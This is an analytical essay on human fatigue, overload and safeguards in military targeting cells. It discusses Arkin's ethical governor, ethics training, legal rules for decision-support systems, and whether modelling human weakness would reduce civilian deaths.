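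The evidence that overload causes errors in a headquarters comes mostly from simulations such as Hubbard and colleagues' model. A commander will object to a cap of 80 files because the enemy may have more than 80 launchers. The cap can allow for this by letting an urgent file displace a less urgent one, or by rising when more qualified reviewers arrive. Shortening the review should not be grounds for raising it. Managers would also have to check that staff did not treat 80 as a quota, and that the software did not rank the files most in need of sceptical review so low that they were missed.

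Duty limits protect the quality of those 15 minutes. A rule against approving strikes after 16 hours awake would have stopped the analyst in the SAFTE example at 23:00, before the score reached the serious-risk band. The rule would have required only an honest report of when the analyst woke up, with no sensor. Aviation has long used such rules. US airline pilots must have ten hours off before duty, including an opportunity for eight hours of sleep, and their permitted duty period is shorter when it starts at night.

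Evidence from hospitals shows how a limit on shift length can fail. In 2020 Landrigan and colleagues reported a trial in six paediatric intensive care units that compared schedules with and without shifts of 24 hours or more. Junior doctors made serious errors more often on the schedule without the long shifts. They also had more patients each on that schedule, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. A targeting cell that shortened its shifts without adding staff could also make more errors. Keeping four reviewers on duty around the clock takes eight people a day on 12-hour shifts and 12 on eight-hour shifts.

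Shorter shifts mean more handovers, and at each one the outgoing crew may forget to mention a bus or a school. Overlapping crews by half an hour would reduce that risk but require more staff time. Duty limits cannot help soldiers like the ground force at Kunduz, who had nobody to relieve them, so the people who review their requests need to be rested.

### Arkin's ethical governor and adaptor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at Georgia Tech, funded by the US Army Research Office, built an "ethical governor" into the software of an armed robot to restrain its use of force. The governor checks each action the software proposes before the robot carries it out. They designed it for autonomous weapons, but a decision-support system could run similar checks on a target nomination.

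The governor first turns sensor data and mission details into logical statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It compares these with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and any breach blocks the attack. It then checks whether the orders require force against this target. If not, the robot holds fire. Otherwise, the governor searches through weapons and release points for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. A table sets the acceptable harm for each of five levels of military necessity, and if every combination exceeds it, the robot does not fire. Changing the stored laws of war requires permission from two people.

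The group tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral inside an approved attack zone. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, though the people in the taxi might still have died.

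*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* notes that the funeral scenario resembles the Kunduz strike. It also points out that Arkin's robot holds fire when uncertain, but that another military could make firing the default.

The governor depends on the data it receives. Arkin's group assumed that a robot would eventually be able to identify targets accurately, with a stated level of certainty. A governor using a database that listed the Minab school as part of a naval base would not have identified a school to protect. The necessity score is another weak point. Its top level permits heavy civilian harm, so a commander under pressure could get a blocked strike approved by rating the target as more important.

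After a strike, the "ethical adaptor" updates a running number that Arkin's group called guilt, although they stressed that the robot feels nothing. The number rises if the harm to civilians clearly exceeds the estimate made before firing, and it can also rise when an operator criticises the robot. As the number passes set thresholds, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first. At the maximum, it loses all of them until a review takes place or an operator overrides the restriction, but it can still carry out reconnaissance. The number never falls during a mission unless an operator intervenes.

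In the group's example, the robot predicted no civilian harm from a bomb, but two civilians died and a nearby building was badly damaged. The two deaths added one point each, the error in predicting deaths added 50, and the error in predicting damage added 25. The program multiplied the total of 77 by 0.75 because the mission was of medium importance, which gave 57.75 out of a maximum of 100. The robot lost access to its bombs and continued with missiles. After a second strike killed more civilians than predicted, it lost access to all its weapons.

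The numbers were arbitrary, as the group said, but the structure also has consequences. For a mission of high importance the multiplier is 0.5, so the same mistake would add only 38.5 points, and the robot would stay armed for longer where its commanders most wanted the target. Deaths that match the estimate do not trigger an increase, no matter how many there are. The adaptor also needs an honest damage assessment, because an analyst who wrote "no civilian casualties observed" without checking would keep the number at zero.

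A targeting cell could adopt the principle without the robot. After an unexpected civilian death, it could lose the authority to approve heavy weapons in populated areas until people outside the unit had reviewed the strike. This would cause delays at a busy time and give staff a new reason to under-report casualties, so someone else would have to count them.

Arkin's tests involved no real weapon, sensor or battlefield. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design, and that researchers in his position hand in the work and "get little or no feedback". *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a method for judging whether an autonomous weapon is legally and ethically ready for use.

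### Battlefield ethics training

A second reviewer who is afraid to contradict a friend will catch few mistakes, however good the display is. *Battlefield ethics training* (Thompson and Jetly, 2014) describes a survey of US soldiers and marines during the war in Iraq. Fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour, and about 10% said they had mistreated a civilian when it was not necessary. Roughly 80% had received training on the treatment of non-combatants, but about a quarter had faced ethical situations in which they were unsure how to respond.

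The US military introduced training seven to eight months into a year-long deployment. Soldiers watched film clips about moral dilemmas in war and discussed them in small groups with their own leaders. Afterwards they reported less mistreatment of civilians and their property, and said they were more willing to report their peers. The evaluation relied on the soldiers' own accounts and compared them with the same soldiers' answers from before the training, so some of the change could come from the passage of time or from soldiers knowing what the organisers wanted to hear.

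Thompson and Jetly argue that classroom lessons are not enough and that ethical problems belong in demanding field exercises, where people practise while tired and short of time. They want some of the problems to have no right answer. For a targeting cell, this could mean a simulated night shift with poor video and an impatient commander, in which the right decision is sometimes to refuse. The training would take staff away from their work, and its effects may fade. It may be most valuable for making people willing to use the other safeguards, because someone still has to raise the contrary evidence that a screen displays.

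### One nomination through a combined interface

The following times are invented. The software nominates the warehouse at 03:40. Without safeguards, a reviewer might spend six minutes reading the file and confirming the label.

With these measures, the analyst first sees the truck without a label and writes "launcher, 60% sure". The software then shows its own answer, also "launcher". A panel of contrary evidence shows that three of the reports come from one informant and that the newest image of the street is 14 months old. Four people are asleep in the yard, and the display counts them as civilians because nobody has identified them. A planner notes that the yard is usually empty by noon. The system blocks approval because it has no current image of the building across the road, and a drone needs 25 minutes to take one. Meanwhile, a second reviewer who cannot see the first verdict writes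 "launcher or drilling rig, cannot tell".

| Safeguard | Minutes of work added | Error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the label | 2 | Seeing a launcher because the software said so |
| Contrary evidence | 3 | Treating one informant as three |
| Status of each person | 1 | Leaving the people in the yard out of the estimate |
| Other options | 2 | Striking at night when the yard empties by noon |
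| Completeness check | 1 | Missing the school that has opened across the road |
| Separate second review | 15 | A first analyst who is too ready to say "launcher" |

The safeguards add 24 minutes of work. They delay the strike by 34 minutes, because the second review happens while the drone is on its way. The commander then decides to keep watching, and daylight shows a drill on the back of the truck. If it had been a launcher, waiting would have given it several hours to fire.

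The longer review greatly reduces the cell's capacity. Four reviewers with 40 working hours between them could process 400 files in a shift at six minutes a file, but only 80 at 30 minutes. Some of that capacity can be recovered, because a file that the first analyst rejects does not need the remaining steps. But a commander who had counted on 400 would notice the shortfall immediately and might never learn about the family in the yard.

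Some errors would get through all six safeguards. If the new image showed a school that every database listed as a barracks, both reviewers might believe the databases. If headquarters had ordered the cell to accept 20 civilian deaths for each launcher, the strike could go ahead even though the interface accurately showed the expected civilian deaths.

### What the rules require of designers

The binding rules that clearly reach decision-support systems mostly bind the people who use them. The rules written for designers are mostly about weapons.

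| Rule | Status | Reaches decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions in attack (Additional Protocol I and customary law) | Binding on armed forces | Yes, through the attacks they inform |
| Legal review of new weapons (Article 36 of the same treaty) | Binding on states that have ratified it | Disputed |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | Generally not, unless they are part of a weapon system |
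| US civilian-harm policy | Internal Pentagon policy | Yes, through the operations they support |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Voluntary | Yes |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No treaty in force | Mostly outside their scope |

The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies whatever software staff use. An interface that leaves no time for verification makes this duty hard to fulfil, although the duty does not specify a display design or shift length. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine, when it develops or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether international law would prohibit its use. Lawyers disagree about whether this requirement covers software that only recommends targets. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, reviews weapons under its own policy.

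The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires rigorous testing, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it generally does not cover a program that suggests a target, even though it covers the missile that strikes the target once a person has chosen it.

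That boundary is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine classifies them that way. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meaningful Human Command* that software that only describes a situation can still influence what a commander decides.

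The directive is also due to change. As of March 2026, the latest version dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Designers therefore need to check which version applies to them. The memorandum also makes commanders at every level personally accountable for its terms on military AI (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which gives them a reason to be careful but does not provide more reviewers.

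Congress may add binding requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. If it becomes law, the bill would require ways for operators to supervise and stop a system, records of how the system selected targets, and a database of failures and near misses, which could reveal drift before anyone died. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

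US civilian-harm policy deals more directly with human error. The Pentagon's 2022 action plan called for measures against misidentifying targets, including some to counter confirmation bias, and an instruction in December 2023 made the effort standing policy. A defence secretary can rewrite such a policy or cut the staff who carry it out, and in March 2025 news organisations reported that the Pentagon was planning to close the offices responsible for it.

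The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration expressly includes decision-support systems. It says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding.

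At the UN talks in Geneva, a group of government experts discusses weapons that select and attack targets. Hepworth and colleagues report that the group long discussed "meaningful human control" and now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group works by consensus, and any treaty it produced would bind only the states that ratified it.

None of these rules sets a maximum shift length or a minimum review time for targeting staff, so such limits are left to individual forces and units. The Cove, an Australian Army website, has published five draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting, because formal doctrine had not yet provided any.

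## Would modelling human weakness make the use of force more restrained?

The argument that modelling fatigue, stress and pressure would reduce needless killing has four premises:

1. Fatigue, stress and organisational pressure cause some unnecessary killing.
2. A system can estimate these conditions well enough to act on them.
3. The system can respond in ways that reduce such killing.
4. The organisation will keep those responses switched on and will not spend the gain on more strikes.

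Experiments and investigations make it likely that fatigue, stress and organisational pressure cause some deaths, though nobody knows how many in targeting. Estimates of how these conditions affect performance are good enough to compare rosters but poor for predicting how one person will perform on a given night. Duty limits, independent second reviews and similar responses should help, but nobody seems to have tested them in a targeting cell.

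The last premise is about how an organisation behaves, so better sensors and equations cannot make it true.

### Keeping the safeguards on

Everyone in the cell notices the time a safeguard takes on every shift, but they can't see the deaths it prevents. After a few quiet months, a commander may well conclude that the safeguard is unnecessary.

*Bad, Mad, and Cooked* (Devitt, 2022) describes a civilian case in which a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. Uber had turned down the car's safety settings because test drivers found them too sensitive and distracting. The year before, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. That left the operator with nobody to talk to, and with less to do, because the cars by then made mistakes much more rarely. The operator was on a phone, and the car sounded its alert 0.2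 seconds before the impact.

Uber had in effect used the software's improvement to cut its crew. If fatigue monitoring lowered the error rate, a headquarters short of analysts might likewise decide that each file now needs only one reviewer.

In war, the need for speed is a further reason to switch safeguards off. Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, discusses armed drones that would fly beside a piloted jet under the pilot's supervision. One proposal is to slow the drones' AI so that the pilot can keep up, but Enemark points out that this could conflict with the need to outpace the enemy. A targeting cell that slows its queue at 4 a.m. while rockets are landing would face the same conflict.

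Armed forces have their own reasons to keep some safeguards, because exhausted crews collide with other ships and fire on their own side. But this self-interest protects a force's own people better than it protects civilians in another country, whose deaths the force may not record.

### Spending the gain on more strikes

Suppose monitoring works so well that it raises the invented targeting cell's accuracy from the level of a bad night to that of a rested one. As before, one person in ten is a combatant. The table shows what happens if headquarters then sends the cell more work.

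| | People assessed | Combatants identified | Civilians misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad night, no monitoring | 1,000 | 84 | 218 |
| Monitoring, same workload | 1,000 | 84 | 143 |
| Monitoring, 50% more work | 1,500 | 126 | 214 |
| Monitoring, twice the work | 2,000 | 168 | 286 |

Once the workload has grown by about 52%, the cell misidentifies as many civilians as it did without monitoring. Beyond that point, more civilians are in danger than without monitoring, although each decision is more accurate.

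A commander could answer that the cell now misidentifies 1.7 civilians for every combatant it finds, down from 2.6. This is a fair defence if the extra strikes replace something worse, such as shelling the town, but not if they hit people whom nobody would otherwise have attacked. To find out which is happening, an organisation would have to track the total number of civilians harmed as well as the error rate, and compare its strikes with what it had planned before the system arrived.

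A military could also make its promise more credible by fixing the number of files per shift before installing the system, logging every time someone turns off a safeguard, and letting people outside the unit read the log. A regulator sets duty limits for US airline pilots, and airlines cannot waive them on busy days, but no outside body has the power to impose such limits on targeting staff.

### Keeping people killing for longer

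If a model can predict when an analyst will become unreliable, a commander can use the prediction to schedule rest or to give the analyst a stimulant instead.

Air forces have long used drugs to keep crews awake. According to Enemark, the Royal Air Force gave its crews Benzedrine, an amphetamine, on long missions in the Second World War, and the US Air Force authorised another amphetamine during the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War. The US Air Force later replaced it with the alertness drug modafinil because of concerns about impaired judgement and addiction. Both sides can use this history, since the air force gave up a drug that might have harmed its pilots' judgement but kept using drugs to keep them awake.

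Live monitoring could serve the same purpose. Designers of the Tempest, a fighter aircraft that Britain is developing with Italy and Japan, reportedly plan to put sensors in the pilot's helmet. If the pilot's brain signals showed overwhelming stress or unconsciousness, the AI could take over. That might save the pilot's life, but in an armed aircraft it might also allow a mission to continue when nobody is fit to supervise it. A 2021 joint paper by the British and German defence ministries predicted that unmanned systems could greatly increase each person's combat effect within 30 years, and that augmenting people would probably help to bring this about. Planners with that aim would see fatigue mainly as a limit on how much combat effect each person can produce.

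The best argument for giving officers stimulants is that alert people probably make fewer mistakes. When nobody can relieve an exhausted officer, that officer may keep approving strikes even without a stimulant. This argument is persuasive in an emergency, but less so as a standing policy. Sleep-deprived students shot more unarmed people in a computer task, and caffeine did not prevent this, so a drug might raise an officer's alertness score and leave the officer just as ready to shoot. Anyone who defends longer shifts on these grounds needs evidence that the drug improves people's choice of targets.

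### Certifying a tempo nobody could handle

A fitness score measures the operator's condition but not the demands of the job. A cell of 20 working at the US Army's target rate would have 72 seconds per decision. Even if everyone were rested and calm, nobody would have time to discover that three reports came from one informant. Their headquarters could still truthfully say that only certified personnel had approved the strikes.

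Militaries have used technical quality to justify violence before. An article in *Alternatives Humanitaires* dates the rhetoric of precision to the Gulf War, when television showed guided missiles that made up a tiny fraction of the weapons used. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl argues that militaries increasingly use the law of armed conflict to justify destruction, and that decision-support software sold as accurate and objective could give this practice a new appearance of protecting people. Certificates of fitness could add to that appearance. This last point is an argument by analogy, since no force is yet known to have defended its tempo by citing its operators' scores.

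A headquarters would probably defend a fast tempo with or without fitness certificates, but without any measurements its critics would have nothing to check. A certificate could also specify the workload. If a cell were certified "fit to review four files an hour until 02:00", giving each decision 72 seconds would breach the certificate. However, the people who write the certificate may be the ones who want the fast tempo.

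### Who takes the blame

Suppose the system gives an analyst a fitness score of 62% at 4 a.m., and the analyst then confirms the wrong truck as a target. The commander can say the analyst saw the score and chose to stay. But the record could also count against the commander, who may have seen the score and kept the analyst on duty. If the score had been 90%, the commander could say the system had rated the analyst as fit.

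Devitt proposes that people are morally to blame only if they understand the situation, are capable of acting rightly and are free to do so. An exhausted analyst may no longer be capable of acting rightly, and one whose request for relief was refused was not free to do so. Ignorance is no excuse for people who kept themselves uninformed, and the same reasoning might apply to an analyst who took off the monitoring ring to avoid a bad score.

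Militaries tend to attribute civilian deaths to "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad" ones, who have lost the ability to make decisions. Devitt adds "cooked" apples, good people whom the organisation has put in an impossible position. They risk becoming what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they only partly controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

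Devitt's military example is the Kunduz hospital strike, after which the United States disciplined 12 of the 16 people involved. Devitt objects that nobody higher up took responsibility for the systems that led to the strike. The 12 included a general, so the discipline extended beyond the crew, but disciplining people involved in one strike does not establish who was responsible for the equipment and procedures they had to use.

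A record of impairment could help to shift blame to more senior people. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court said it would be easier to find fault with decisions about training or equipment made before deployment, when there was time to assess the risks, than with decisions made in the field. That case concerned harm to British soldiers, so it does not establish a duty to civilians. But the reasoning suggests looking at whoever approved a roster that the model had predicted would leave analysts at 62%.

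There is also the question of how much a person contributes to a decision that software has largely shaped. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, calculate the human share as

share = H(X|Y)/H(X)

Here X is the person's choice and Y is the software's label. H(X) is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once the label is known. The share is 0% if the person always follows the label and 100% if the label has no bearing on the choice.

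In a test of the measure, 60 students had to spot faulty factory items from the length of a rectangle, with a red or green light as the software's advice. In one comparison, the software had a sensitivity (d′) of 2.3. By this measure, students who were just as good at the task should ideally have contributed 47%, but they contributed 60%. Students with a d′ of only 1 should have contributed 12% but contributed 46%. Together with the software, these weaker students reached a d′ of 2.0, below the software's own 2.3, so they would have done better to follow the light.

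If an analyst's d′ fell from 2.3 to 1 during a night shift, the ideal contribution would fall by about three-quarters, but the analyst would still have the same formal responsibility for signing off. This is only an illustration, because the students weren't tired, and Douer and Meyer warn that their model does not directly apply when fatigue changes performance over time. The measure is an average over many decisions, so it cannot be used to assign blame for a single strike. A high share also doesn't show that someone took care, since a person who answered at random would score 100%.

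The calculation may be most useful before deployment. If it shows that an approver will add almost nothing, designers can change the job before anyone is held responsible for doing it. As a complementary method, Devitt suggests asking operators at which points in a decision they felt responsible, free to apply their own judgement and capable of making the choice. An organisation that used neither method would struggle to argue later that the approver had been in control.

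### Scores in place of judgement

Numbers can also change how people think about a decision. US forces used to set casualty cut-off values, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed a more senior officer's approval. The cut-off could easily come to look like an allowance. With a cut-off of ten, a strike expected to kill nine people might seem to need no further thought. The Pentagon had officially abandoned these values by 2018.

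Dorsey argues that relying too heavily on computational models risks displacing the contextual judgement that proportionality requires. A fitness score could have a similar effect. If an officer scores 78%, just above the usual threshold for alertness, colleagues might stop asking whether the officer has understood the file.

A designer can reply that the score measures the condition of the person judging, not the judgement itself. Greipl argues in a Lieber Institute article that the law of armed conflict assumes an idealised decision-maker who is rational, free of emotion and in control of technology. This offers some support for modelling fatigue, since such a model at least starts from the fact that real officers are not like that.

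It is hard to measure a person's condition without also measuring their response to the case. An officer might slow down and have a faster pulse because there is a family in the yard. Software that treats these as signs of impairment could pass the case to somebody calmer, removing the one person who was troubled by it. A simple safeguard would be to let a bad score cancel an approval but never a refusal. Greipl also mentions research on software that helps people notice and manage their emotions. This could help a frightened officer think, provided that "managing" an emotion does not mean ignoring what caused it.

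### Replacing people with machines

If fear, anger and fatigue cause needless deaths, a force could try to replace soldiers with robots. Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually behave better in battle than soldiers. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It can be free of fear and anger, and of the scenario fulfilment that investigators blamed for the errors aboard the Vincennes. It could also combine more sources of information before firing and report soldiers who break the rules.

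Arkin relies on a 2006 US survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians, and 17% of all respondents agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. He expects machines to do better than people, but not to be perfect. He acknowledges unsolved problems, including how a machine would tell combatants from civilians. Machine vision has improved greatly since he wrote, but a person's legal status often depends on facts that aren't visible.

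The argument about self-protection matters less in a targeting cell, where the staff are usually out of danger. The argument about scenario fulfilment is stronger, because an analyst at a desk can also become attached to a theory. But software trained mainly on pictures of launchers may also mistake a drilling rig for one.

Critics reply that emotions restrain people as well as provoke them. Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, concedes that emotions can lead to revenge killings and cruelty, but argues that empathy and caution are an important check on violence. In a study Arkin cites, only 15% of 400 American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80% had had the opportunity. Arkin uses this to show how hard it is to make people fight, but it might equally show a reluctance to kill that machines would lack.

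The study offers weak support for either reading. Historians have questioned how S. L. A. Marshall arrived at its figures, and soldiers who did not fire may have been frightened rather than merciful. Their restraint also spared enemy soldiers, who were lawful targets, so the study does not show that pity protects civilians more often than anger harms them.

Wilson also argues that AI is no more predictable than people because nobody can fully explain its outputs. This goes too far, since testers can measure how often a system is wrong without knowing why. The more serious problem is that a war may differ from the test conditions.

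Pressures on the people who build and command machines can also affect how those machines use force. Arkin's list of possible causes of war crimes includes unclear orders, shortages of personnel and pressure to produce a high body count. Commanders and programmers would still face these pressures when setting a weapon's threshold for firing, even if the weapon had no emotions. The makers' assumptions can also cause errors, as in Greipl's example of software that looks for threats in the way people walk and might flag a disabled civilian. One soldier with that prejudice endangers the people nearby, but software can repeat the error wherever a force uses it.

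Some critics object to autonomous weapons however accurate they are, so no reduction in errors would answer their objection. *Robots and Respect*, which reviews the debate between Arkin and his opponents, finds that the case for calling such weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

A force can also use many of a machine's strengths while leaving the decision to a person. Devitt cites a Center for Naval Analyses study of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, which identified four tasks for AI. It could warn that civilians have entered the area, that the scene no longer matches an earlier casualty estimate, that the vehicle being watched may not be the one the intelligence described, or that a building carries a protected symbol. None of these tasks requires an estimate of the operator's fatigue.

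### What each side must establish

Supporters of modelling human weakness need all four premises to be true. The premise about the organisation requires evidence from a whole campaign, including the days when commanders most wanted the safeguards turned off. That evidence has to show fewer unnecessary deaths in total as well as fewer errors per decision.

Opponents who only doubt that modelling fatigue and stress would make the use of force more restrained need to refute just one premise of the argument for it. Opponents who claim that modelling makes killing worse have more to prove, because they must show that an armed force used the models to lengthen shifts, raise the tempo of operations or deflect blame, and that it would not have done so without them.

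Supporters of replacing people with machines also believe that human weakness causes needless deaths, but they do not need to estimate anyone's fatigue. They have to show that machines would cause fewer needless deaths than rested staff with good software and enough time, since outperforming exhausted staff would only show that the staff needed rest. Their argument also depends on how the organisation behaves, because a commander under pressure could lower the threshold for firing in every machine at once.
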